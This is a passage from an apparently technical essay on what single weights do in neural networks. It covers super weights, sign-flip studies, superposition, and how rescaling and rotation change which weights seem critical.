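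In a control run on OLMo-1B, training 4,096 randomly chosen positions in the down projections, excluding the chosen set, raised accuracy to 64.18%. A low-rank update, which changes a whole matrix in a coordinated way, reached 68.77% in the same layers. So neither the small number of trained weights nor the choice of layer explains the collapse, though the control is a single run on one model.

Subramanian and colleagues describe this as a failure of training super weights. How accurate that is depends on which weights they trained, which they describe inconsistently. In their methods and results, they describe the trained weights as the largest by magnitude, but in their limitations they say they used the coordinates found from activation spikes. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B, so a trained set of 100 or more must consist almost entirely of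 other weights, however they chose it.

The test supports the narrower claim that adjusting many very large weights while holding the rest fixed can wreck a model. Subramanian and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, which leads to a large gradient and then to another large change. They offer this as an explanation but don't claim to have proved it. In one run, the training loss itself rose from 2 to 202, which looks like instability. They report only one learning rate, so smaller steps might have avoided the problem.

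It is also possible that one or two true super weights in the set caused all the damage, since zeroing thousands of other large weights in Llama-7B was nearly harmless. Training the same set again with the known super weights frozen would help separate these explanations.

### Negating a weight

Computers usually store the sign of a number in one bit, so flipping that bit negates a weight. Faulty or compromised hardware can flip bits, which is why most of the evidence on negation comes from research on reliability and security.

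Negating a weight is usually harmless too. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped the signs of randomly chosen weights in 48 image classifiers. For many of them, even 100,000 flips did not consistently lower accuracy.

A few particular flips are disastrous. In Mask R-CNN, a network that finds and outlines objects in photographs, one flip reduced the score for locating objects from 0.38 to 0.01. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model, two flips reduced accuracy on 50 maths questions from 78% to 0%, and the model repeated the same sentence over and over. A different single flip reduced accuracy to about 22%.

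Galil and colleagues also made random flips in three language models. Accuracy fell from 78% to 70% in Qwen3-30B-A3B after 27 flips, from 86% to 80% in Qwen3-4B after 100, and from 94% to 92% in Nemotron Nano after 100. The researchers think random flips may do more harm in language models than in image classifiers, because a model that writes text one token at a time can compound its errors. But with 50 questions, these drops amount to four questions, three and one, which are too small to show much either way.

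After one flip, a version of Mask R-CNN with a larger core network still traced the outline of a dog accurately but gave it the wrong label. The standard score counts such a detection as a failure, so a score near zero made the network look more broken than it was. Galil and colleagues had changed only the part of the network that extracts features from the image, which probably explains why the part that draws outlines still worked.

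Galil and colleagues show an example from an image classifier's first layer in which flipping the sign of one weight ruins a filter that detects horizontal edges. A textbook filter of this type covers a three-by-three patch of pixels, with weights of 1, 2, 1 in the top row, zeros in the middle row and −1, −2, −1 in the bottom row. On a patch of even brightness, the top and bottom rows cancel and the output is 0. If the 2 becomes −2, the top row sums to 0 instead of 4, so the filter responds to brightness even without an edge, giving −4 on an even patch of brightness 1. Zeroing the same weight would give −2 on that patch, which is half the error.

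*Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), an earlier study of small image classifiers, found that flipping the sign of a weight did no severe damage. It attributes this to most weights lying between −1 and 1, so a flip changes them by at most 2. This limits the change in the weight, but not the change in the output, because later layers can amplify it. The later results for larger networks show how much this amplification can matter.

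### Importance without selectivity

When zeroing a weight ruins everything a model does, the weight is very important but not very selective, because the model needs it for almost everything. Removing the super weight in Llama-7B raised perplexity on both web text and Wikipedia, and lowered accuracy on all seven sets of questions, which cover topics from science to everyday physical tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method for describing weights would reveal little about such a weight, because it identifies the contexts where a weight matters more than elsewhere.

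A large effect can therefore be less informative than a small one. If zeroing a weight raised the loss only after the word "import" in Python code, we would have a clue about its role even if the average effect were tiny. If zeroing it turned all the network's output into gibberish, the weight could be supplying a constant that later layers rely on, carrying information about the text, or keeping another signal within its normal range, and the ablation would look much the same in each case.

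What we know about the role of super weights comes from tracing activations. Sun and colleagues interpreted massive activations as constants that act like biases. Restoring the activation in Llama-7B by hand partly tests this, since it puts back a fixed value without the weight that normally creates it. The partial recovery suggests that the constant explains some of the super weight's effect. Researchers have also asked whether super weights cause attention sinks, the tendency of attention layers to focus heavily on the first token. Yu and colleagues found that the sinks survived when they removed the super weights, but Wesel found that removing them in Qwen3-MoE reduced attention to the first token. The answer may differ between models.

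Older work on neurons also found that the easily interpreted ones were no more important than the confusing ones. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) describes experiments at DeepMind in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers one at a time and in groups. Some neurons were easy to interpret because they responded only to one category, such as cats, while others responded to a seemingly random mixture of images. There was little relationship between how selective a neuron was and how much accuracy fell without it.

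Morcos and Barrett's result does not transfer directly to weights, because selectivity in their study refers to which images activate a neuron, which is different from which inputs a network handles worse when a weight is missing. They also report that networks that had memorised their training images were more easily damaged than networks that could classify new ones.

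## Why one weight takes part in many computations

Most weights have almost no effect when zeroed, partly because a network has so many of them and partly because a matrix spreads each connection between features over many weights. If a feature is a direction that involves many units, a connection from one feature to another involves all the weights between those units, and each of those weights also belongs to many other connections. Changing one weight therefore alters many connections slightly rather than changing one in isolation.

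The algebra behind this is exact, but it assumes that features do not line up with single units, and researchers disagree about whether that is true.

### A connection as a pattern of weights

Take a weight matrix W and leave the nonlinearity aside for now. A feature a on the sending side has a direction with coordinates a_1, a_2 and so on, one for each sending unit. A feature b on the receiving side has coordinates b_1, b_2 and so on. Both directions have length 1, so the squares of the coordinates add up to 1. When a is present at full strength, the matrix outputs Wa, and the strength of the connection from a to b is how far that output lies along b:

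connection from a to b = bᵀWa = the sum of b_i × W_ij × a_j over all i and j.

Every weight contributes to this sum unless one of its two coordinates is zero.

The simplest matrix that turns a into b has the product b_i × a_j in row i and column j. Mathematicians call such a table an outer product and write it uvᵀ, where u is the direction the matrix writes and v is the direction it reads. With a = (0.8, −0.6) and b = (0.6, 0.8), the outer product baᵀ is

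| | From unit 1 | From unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To unit 1 | 0.48 | −0.36 |
| To unit 2 | 0.64 | −0.48 |

If the input is a, the output is exactly b. If the input is (0.6, 0.8), which is at right angles to a, the output is zero. Both results depend on all four weights. Zeroing the 0.48 weakens the connection from a to b from 1 to 0.77. It also creates a connection that the original matrix did not have, because the input (0.6, 0.8) now produces −0.288 in the first output unit.

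A pattern can also extend over several matrices. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that uses a single mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism's weights may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but together they form one direction in the space of all the network's weights. Moving the weights along that direction changes the output when the network is using the fact, but removing the whole pattern should change nothing when it isn't. The paper tested this idea only on toy models whose mechanisms were already known, so it remains a conjecture for large networks.

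### A weight as a sum of contributions

A trained matrix has to carry many connections at once, so it is a sum of outer products with different strengths:

W = c_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + c_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … .

Each weight is the sum of what all these patterns contribute at its position. The contributions cannot be worked out from the weight alone, since 0.05 could be 0.03 + 0.02 or 0.40 − 0.35. A weight close to zero may be the result of two strong patterns cancelling. Many different sets of outer products also add up to the same matrix, so working out which ones a network uses is a separate research problem.

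The effect of a change is much easier to calculate. Adding δ to the weight in row i and column j adds δ × b_i × a_j to the connection from a to b, because that weight appears in the sum only once. This holds for every pair of features, including pairs whose connection does nothing useful.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose both sides of a two-by-two matrix represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). This triangle is one of the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks. Now add δ to the top-left weight. Only the first coordinates matter, and these are 1, −½ and −½, so the nine connections change as follows:

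| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To feature 1 | δ | −δ/2 | −δ/2 |
| To feature 2 | −δ/2 | δ/4 | δ/4 |
| To feature 3 | −δ/2 | δ/4 | δ/4 |

One connection changes by δ, four by −δ/2 and four by δ/4. Someone who knew only about feature 1 might describe the weight as the link from feature 1 to itself, and would miss the other eight changes.

Changing several weights together cannot fully solve the problem here. The three directions sum to zero, so the changes in every row and column of the table must also sum to zero. Any change to the matrix therefore alters at least four of the nine connections.

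Overlapping directions cause that difficulty, but a single weight can affect several connections even without overlap. For example, the features (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2) are at right angles to each other and 45 degrees from the axes. Adding δ to the top-left weight changes all four connections between features by δ/2. Adding δ/2 to all four weights changes only the first feature's connection to itself, by δ. There is no superposition here, because there are no more features than dimensions, but both units respond to both features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this arrangement among the ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

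### Thousands of dimensions

A typical coordinate of a random direction in d dimensions is about 1/√d in size, because the squares of all d coordinates add up to 1. The product of two such coordinates is about 1/d, so adding δ to one weight changes a typical connection by about δ/d. With d = 4,000, that is 0.025% of δ.

If each side has d features at right angles to one another, the squares of the changes to all d² connections add up to exactly δ², whatever angle the features make with the axes. The whole change falls on a single connection when the features line up with the units, and spreads across 16 million connections when they point in random directions. Superposition increases the sum of squares to about δ² × (n/d)² when each side has n random features. The triangle gives 2.25δ², which matches this formula for n = 3 and d = 2.

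A rough calculation shows how little ablating one weight changes a typical connection. Suppose 100,000 connections of strength 1, all with random directions, share a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights. A typical weight is then about √100,000 / 4,000, or 0.08, and each connection contributes about 0.3% of that amount. Zeroing the weight changes a typical connection by 0.08 / 4,000, or 0.002% of its strength. Real features do not have random directions and real connections differ in strength, so these figures give only an order of magnitude, but they make it less surprising that so many single-weight ablations have effects close to numerical noise.

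### Are neurons an exception?

Random directions are a poor model of the features in an MLP layer, because the ReLU pulls features towards the neuron axes. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on which axes it uses. For example, it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same vector has the coordinates (√2, 0), and a ReLU acting along those axes would leave it unchanged. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes privileged when the network's structure encourages features to align with it. A purely linear network would have no privileged axes.

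Researchers disagree about how strong this pull is. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as modest, and cites a neuron in ResNet-50 that Dreyer and colleagues found to respond strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares explanations of AlexNet, an older image classifier, based on neurons with those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations were less complete and harder to understand.

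*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, argued almost the opposite. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which had made polysemantic neurons well known. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative in current models. He thinks most apparent mixtures grow step by step during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now says that the cat faces and car fronts detected by the neuron in *Zoom In* share a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that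 the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) later zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass through the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The loss rose by only 2.9%. They also generated short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and their descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range.

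Part of the disagreement is about definitions. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture, and said the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. That objection is hard to dismiss, because "pointed shapes" is one meaning or several depending on how broad a single meaning can be. Tigges and colleagues partly avoid the problem by grouping a neuron's activations by the upstream neurons that drive them and the downstream neurons that use them.

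The sparsity result may also depend on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even a small share of a large network can be far too many neurons for anyone to read. The post is short and nobody has replicated it, but it covers many more models than the original measurement.

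### A readable neuron does not make a readable weight

Even if every neuron had one clear job, most of the argument that one weight takes part in many computations would still hold. A weight in a transformer's MLP layer connects a neuron to one dimension of the residual stream. The layer's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect features to line up with neurons. There is no comparable reason to expect ordinary features to line up with the stream's dimensions, because no nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. The dimensions are not perfectly interchangeable in practice, though, since massive activations occupy single dimensions.

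A neuron's output weights show most clearly why one weight takes part in many computations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. That vector is the neuron's column in the down projection, and each output weight is one coordinate of it. Adding δ to the weight at coordinate i changes the neuron's connection to a stream feature b by δ × b_i. For a random unit direction b, this change is about δ/√d in size, where d is the width of the stream, or δ/63 when d is 4,000.

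When the neurons are clean, changing a weight affects only one neuron's connections, and affects each of them more strongly. It still affects nearly all of that neuron's connections, because the mixing remains on the other side of the matrix.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards predicting "John" on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems polysemantic if we look only at what activates it, but its output vector can be described simply as promoting "John". That description applies to the whole vector, which is a column of thousands of weights. Changing one of those weights makes the push towards "John" slightly stronger or weaker, and slightly changes the neuron's effect on every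 other feature with a nonzero coordinate in that weight's dimension.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact. Their results suggest that even when individual neurons can be interpreted, knowledge may not be located in any one neuron, let alone in one weight.

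The weights in InceptionV1's curve detectors are different because each joins two neurons directly, with no residual stream in between. A nonlinearity at each end makes both sets of axes privileged, so one weight can be a single connection between two features that people can name.

### Superposition in trained language models

The argument depends on features lying at an angle to the axes, with or without superposition. Superposition adds a further difficulty. When a layer has more features than dimensions, some feature directions are combinations of others, so even a carefully chosen pattern of weight changes cannot always alter one connection alone, as in the triangle example.

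Toy networks clearly use superposition under the right conditions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies toy networks in which all features matter equally, and describes three regimes. In the first, the network represents no more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can all be at right angles. In the other two, it represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The network still drops some features in the second regime, but represents them all in the third. It is much harder to establish whether a trained language model represents more features than it has dimensions, because nobody has a list of its features to count.

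The best-known evidence for superposition comes from Bricken and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder to separate a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Later work with such methods has found many features that are easier to interpret than single neurons, and changing some of them alters a model's behaviour in the expected way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. These methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the number of features they return does not show how many the model uses.

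Cammarata goes further and rejects superposition as the explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature apparently spreading into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that would support the superposition explanation. He also retrained the network with architectural improvements, at sizes covering a 300-fold range. He reports that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, and did not combine unrelated things. This is evidence against applying the toy result directly to image classifiers. However, he labels the essay a working hypothesis, and his evidence concerns neurons, not the residual stream of a language model.

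Neurons with one main meaning may strengthen the case for superposition in the residual stream. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. The model's 307,200 neurons all write to a stream of 1,600 dimensions. If the sample is representative, about 215,000 of them have one main meaning, or about 134 for every dimension. Their output directions must overlap heavily unless most of these neurons duplicate one another or later layers keep removing earlier outputs from the stream.

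According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the theory, a single linear map can still recover every combination of active features from a crowded stream if the layer's width is nearly proportional to the square of the number active at once. Doubling the number of active features requires about four times the width. The main limit is therefore how many features are active together, and the total number of features can far exceed the number of dimensions. A weight in a crowded stream would then affect correspondingly many connections, most of them unrelated to the current input.

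### Small effects without a short description

A weight still has a precise effect, which is easy to state in terms of units. The weight in row i and column j adds W_ij times the activation of unit j to the total input of unit i. But someone who wants to know what the weight is for wants a description in terms of two features.

In principle, the effect of the weight from neuron j to neuron i can be described in terms of features. Someone who knew every feature's direction would need the i-th coordinate of each receiving feature and the j-th coordinate of each sending feature. With 100,000 features on each side, those 200,000 numbers would give the weight's effect on all 10 billion connections between features. This description is mathematically compact, but it may not reduce to anything a person would call a purpose.

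Changing a weight mainly affects one connection between features when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. For example, if one input feature and one output feature each lie close to an axis, they might have coordinates of 0.9 where the weight acts, while all other features have coordinates typical of 4,000 dimensions. Adding δ to the weight then changes the connection between those two features by 0.81δ. It changes other connections involving either feature by about 0.014δ, and the remaining connections by about 0.00025δ. In this case, it is a good approximation to call the weight the link between the two features, although thousands of smaller effects remain.

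## Why the same function can have different weights

How many connections a weight takes part in depends on how features are oriented relative to the axes, and some of those axes can be chosen freely. Two networks can therefore have different weights but give identical outputs on every input, and changing a single weight can have different effects in each.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the ways to change a network's weights without changing what it computes. The most relevant here are reordering neurons, scaling them, and rotating the spaces between layers.

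### Reordering and scaling neurons

Take two layers, y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x), and leave the biases aside. Reordering the hidden neurons changes nothing as long as each neuron keeps its own input and output weights. If P is a permutation matrix, which puts the entries of a vector in a new order, the new weights are

W₁ → PW₁ and W₂ → W₂Pᵀ.

As *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains, reordering neurons doesn't change the function because the network applies the same nonlinearity to every neuron, so reordering before the nonlinearity gives the same result as reordering after it. Reordering is also harmless for experiments on single weights, because zeroing a weight has the same effect after it moves to new coordinates.

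Scaling relies on a property of the ReLU: for any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its activation by c, and dividing its output weights by c cancels this:

row i of W₁ → c × row i, and column i of W₂ → column i / c.

Other nonlinearities allow less freedom. With tanh, an S-shaped function, the only such change is to flip the signs of both the input and the output weights. In the gated MLPs of Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, and only one of them passes through a nonlinearity. The weights of the other sum can be multiplied by any nonzero c if the neuron's output weights are divided by c. Halving all of a neuron's output weights, including a super weight, and doubling its weights in the other sum would therefore leave the model's behavior exactly the same, which is another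 reason not to search for super weights by size.

### Fixed nudges and proportional changes

Consider a network with two weights, y = b × ReLU(ax), and positive inputs x. With a = 2 and b = 3 it computes 6x, and with a = 1 and b = 6 it also computes 6x. Changing only a gives:

| Change to a | Output with (2, 3) | Output with (1, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6x | 6x |
| Add 0.1 | 6.3x | 6.6x |
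| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Double | 12x | 12x |
| Negate | 0 | 0 |

Adding 0.1 to the weight has twice the effect in the second network, where the weight is 1, as in the first, where it is 2, because 0.1 is 10% of 1 but 5% of 2. The result depends on how the weights are scaled, even though both networks compute the same function. Zeroing, doubling or negating the weight has the same effect whatever the scale, because these changes multiply it by 0, 2 and −1.

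Measures based on curvature behave the same way. Suppose the loss is ½(y − 6x)² and x = 1. The curvature h with respect to a is b², which is 9 in the first network and 36 in the second, but the estimated increase in loss from zeroing a, ½ha², is 18 in both. Fisher information F and the size of the weight w also depend on the scale when used alone, but ½Fw² does not. This may help explain why Berman and colleagues got poor results when they pruned by Fisher information alone.

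The same problem had already complicated a debate about generalisation, a network's ability to handle new data. Many researchers suspected that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that a ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily sharp minima. In the two-weight network, a = 0.01 and b = 600 still give 6x, but the curvature with respect to a is now 360,000. Both versions give the same outputs on new data, so this kind of sharpness cannot by itself explain how well a network generalises.

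*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) addressed this problem by multiplying the flatness measure by the squared size of the weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) described the general problem as still unsolved, because rescaling individual neurons can change such measures.

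### Rotating the spaces between layers

The residual stream allows a larger change. Choose an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation or reflection, which preserves all lengths and angles. Then replace every vector x in the stream with Qx. The outputs stay the same if

W_out → QW_out for every matrix that writes to the stream, and

W_in → W_inQᵀ for every matrix that reads from it.

The token vectors and any biases added to the stream also need multiplying by Q. A layer that reads from the new stream computes W_inQᵀQx, which equals W_inx because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Every layer has to use the same Q because the stream adds their outputs together. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that the whole transformer then computes the same function as before, provided that its normalisation layers meet certain conditions.

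An attention head has inner spaces of its own. The value matrix W_V produces a vector at each position, attention takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the output matrix W_O writes the result to the stream. Averaging treats all directions alike, so a rotation R cancels:

W_V → RW_V and W_O → W_ORᵀ.

The query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, affect the output only through dot products between the query and key vectors they produce. Applying the same rotation to both sets of vectors preserves these dot products. However, many current models apply a position-dependent transformation to the vectors before taking the dot product, and a general rotation does not commute with it. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) therefore cannot build this rotation into the weights and applies it as a separate step when the model runs.

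### What normalisation layers require

Transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a measure of its length. A rotation preserves length, so

RMSNorm(Qx) = Q RMSNorm(x).

Stretching the stream would change the network's function, because it scales the lengths of different vectors by different factors. *DOTResize* (2025) makes this point about invertible matrices in general.

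RMSNorm usually also multiplies each dimension by its own trained scale, and the order of scaling and rotating affects the result. Moving the scales into W_in, the matrix that multiplies the normalised vector, before rotating solves this problem. W_in becomes W_in diag(α), where α lists the scales.

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates. This removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1), a direction that most rotations would change. SliceGPT builds the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm. After these steps, the rotation preserves the network's function exactly, apart from rounding.

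### One entry of a rotated matrix

Zeroing or doubling a weight has the same effect at any scale, but not after a rotation. If a matrix W writes to the residual stream, rotating the stream by Q turns W into QW. Adding δ to the entry of QW in row i and column j has the same effect as adding δ × Q_ik to the entry of W in row k and column j, for every k. This changes all of column j in W, which contains all the output weights of one neuron. For a matrix that reads from the stream, the equivalent change is to a whole row.

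For example, suppose a neuron has output weights (3, 1) in a two-dimensional stream. The orthogonal matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 turns them into (2.83, 1.41). Zeroing the second weight in the new network leaves (2.83, 0), which is (2, 2) in the original coordinates. Zeroing the second weight in the original network leaves (3, 0). The two networks therefore compute different functions after the neuron's second output weight is zeroed in each, even though they computed the same function before.

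Zeroing one of a neuron's output weights removes the part of its output that lies along one axis of the stream. Rotating the stream changes which direction that axis represents. The result of changing a single stream weight therefore depends on the choice of axes as well as on the network.

### A super weight after rotation

Super weights are the hardest case for this argument, because zeroing one can destroy a language model's ability to generate text. In Llama-2-7B, Yu and colleagues found a super weight that connects neuron 7,890 of an early MLP layer to dimension 2,533 of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

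Quantisation research shows how rotating a model would affect a single weight. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A four-bit number has only 16 possible values, so one very large entry stretches the range and leaves few distinct values for the rest. *DFRot* (2024) describes a series of methods, starting with QuIP, that rotate a model before quantising it to remove such outliers. QuaRot uses a randomised Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size. In 4,096 dimensions, every entry is 1/64 or −1/64.

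Suppose the super weight is 1 and the neuron's other output weights are zero. After the rotation, the neuron has 4,096 output weights, each ±1/64. Zeroing one of them has the same effect as reducing the super weight in the original network by 1/4,096 and adding or subtracting 1/4,096 at every other position in its column. Repeating the original ablation in the rotated network would require zeroing all 4,096 weights.

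In a real column, the other weights also contribute to each rotated entry. But zeroing a rotated entry of size v changes the value at the super weight's position by only v/64, so removing any single weight from the rotated column probably wouldn't be catastrophic.

Researchers have checked the same arithmetic on activations. In QuaRot's published example, the input to an MLP in the tenth layer of Llama-2-7B has clear outliers before rotation and none after. *SignRot* (2026), a later method, gives the example of a massive activation of about 100, which contributes an equal amount to every channel after a Hadamard rotation. With 4,096 channels, that amount would be about 1.6.

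No published experiment seems to have rotated a known super weight and then zeroed the resulting entries one at a time. The closest measurement is in *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026), which studies hardware faults in models with eight-bit weights. In Llama-2-7B, flipping a single bit in an attention layer raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800. The bit was in a weight that multiplies the most active of the layer's 4,096 input channels. After a Hadamard rotation of those inputs, causing the same damage required changing 4,095 weights.

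That number follows almost entirely from the algebra, and it doesn't show whether the rotated model has some other weak point. Liu and Chen therefore also ran a gradient-guided search for the most damaging bits in eight models, with and without the Hadamard rotation. The unrotated models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 bit flips. The three smallest rotated models took 40, 43 and 80 flips to pass it, and the other five were still below that perplexity after 100 flips.

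This is good evidence that rotation removes single points of failure, but it does not settle whether the same is true of super weights. Liu and Chen rotated the inputs of each layer, flipped bits instead of zeroing weights, and did not test known super weights. A flipped bit may also change a weight less in a rotated model, because the largest weights help set the size of each quantisation step. In *Any Orthogonal Transform Will Do*, Zeinali, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that rotating an image model narrowed the range of its weights and activations with every orthogonal transform they tried.

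Rotation can also create a critical weight. For any neuron, some rotation aligns its output vector with one axis of the residual stream. The neuron then has a single nonzero output weight, and zeroing that weight removes everything the neuron contributes. A model that depends heavily on one neuron therefore has an equivalent version that depends just as heavily on one weight.

### Why some axes are more natural

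One reply is that these rewritings are all mathematically possible but not equally natural. This is clearly right for the neurons in an MLP layer, since the nonlinearity allows little more than reordering and scaling them. A weight that joins two such neurons directly, as in InceptionV1, still connects the same two neurons after any reordering or scaling.

The function does not determine the axes of the residual stream, but training still seems to favour some of them. Rotating a trained stream removes outliers, which would not happen if training favoured no axes, because the stream would then already look much like a randomly rotated one. The list of super weights in Yu and colleagues also suggests that training favours some axes. All four in OLMo-7B write to dimension 269, although they are in four different layers, and all three in Llama-30B write to dimension 5,633.

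This preference is stronger in some models than in others. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* reports that one channel in LLaDA-8B has activations up to five times as large as those of the next-largest outlier, while no single channel dominates in Llama-3.1-8B.

*CurveTQ* (2026), a quantisation method that avoids rotation, uses these differences between axes to give more precision to weights where the loss is more sensitive. A random rotation evens out the sensitivities, which makes this weighting nearly redundant. The paper hypothesises, but does not prove, that the trained axes of language models differ enough to make rotation unnecessary.

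The axes more plausibly come from normalisation layers, which have a separate trained scale for each dimension, and from training algorithms such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight individually. A penalty on large weights probably doesn't determine the axes, because rotating a matrix leaves its sum of squares unchanged. The penalty does favour particular scales: among all pairs with ab = 6, the sum a² + b² is smallest when both weights are √6, or about 2.45.

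For some purposes, though, other axes work better than the trained ones. SliceGPT rotates the residual stream so that its axes follow the directions in which activations vary most, then deletes the rows and columns of the weight matrices for the directions in which they vary least. It removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2-70B while keeping 99% of its accuracy on test questions. The choice of axes therefore affects which weights seem dispensable.

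A super weight is still a real property of the model as trained, and anyone who prunes or quantises that model has to protect it. The rotated version shows only that the function does not have to depend on a single number. Both versions have a neuron that writes strongly in one direction. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) shows that this is hard to see from the weight matrix alone. When the matrix in Llama-2-7B was approximated as a sum of outer products, it took at least 1,500 of them to restore the super weight. The super weight's importance depends on the neuron's large activation as well as on the matrix.

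Rotation doesn't change the virtual weights that Turner and colleagues studied, because the rotation matrix Q cancels in the product: (W_inQᵀ)(QW_out) = W_inW_out. Scaling a neuron still changes the size of its virtual weights, but setting a virtual weight to zero has the same effect at any scale.

### Flat directions

Scaling and rotation can be arbitrarily small, so they create directions in which the loss stays exactly flat. In the two-weight network, all the pairs with ab = 6 lie on a curve along which the loss is constant. Rotating a 4,096-dimensional stream gives 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, or about 8.4 million, independent flat directions. That is only about 0.1% of the number of weights in a seven-billion-weight model, although there may be many other flat directions that do not come from rotation.

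Following a flat direction usually means changing several weights together. Raising a by 10% changes the output, but dividing b by 1.1 at the same time cancels that change. A weight can therefore have a large effect when changed alone, even if changing it together with other weights has no effect.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which takes such directions into account when measuring a model's complexity. Classical statistics often assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum, so that each parameter adds equally to the complexity. Watanabe's theory instead uses the volume of parameter space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

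If the loss is a parabola in all d directions, each direction adds ½ to λ, so λ is d/2. A direction adds ¼ if the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance, and nothing if the loss is exactly flat. The two-weight network has one curved direction and one flat one, so its λ is ½, the same as for a model with one parameter. This value is the same at (2, 3) and (1, 6), and rotation does not change it. But λ describes the whole region around a minimum, so it does not show how important any single weight is or what role it has.

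## Why single-weight effects do not add up

Changing several weights in a network together usually has a different effect from the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. It arises because weights act jointly in many ways. For example, if two weights must multiply to 6, a change to one can cancel a change to the other.

Suppose a unit works as long as its weights a and b satisfy a + b ≥ 1, and training has left both at 1. Zeroing either one leaves a total of 1, so the unit still works, but zeroing both leaves 0, and it fails. Anyone who tested the weights one at a time would conclude that neither matters. This interaction is called redundancy, because either weight is enough on its own.

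Interactions can also make the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect. If the unit needed a + b ≥ 2, zeroing either weight would break it, and zeroing the other as well would do no further harm. The sum of the separate effects would then be twice the joint effect.

### Two weights and a cross-term

The parabola for one weight extends to two weights with one extra term. Take two weights that both have the value 1 and a curvature of 1, in a network at a minimum of the loss. Changing them by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss by

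½δ₁² + ½δ₂² + cδ₁δ₂,

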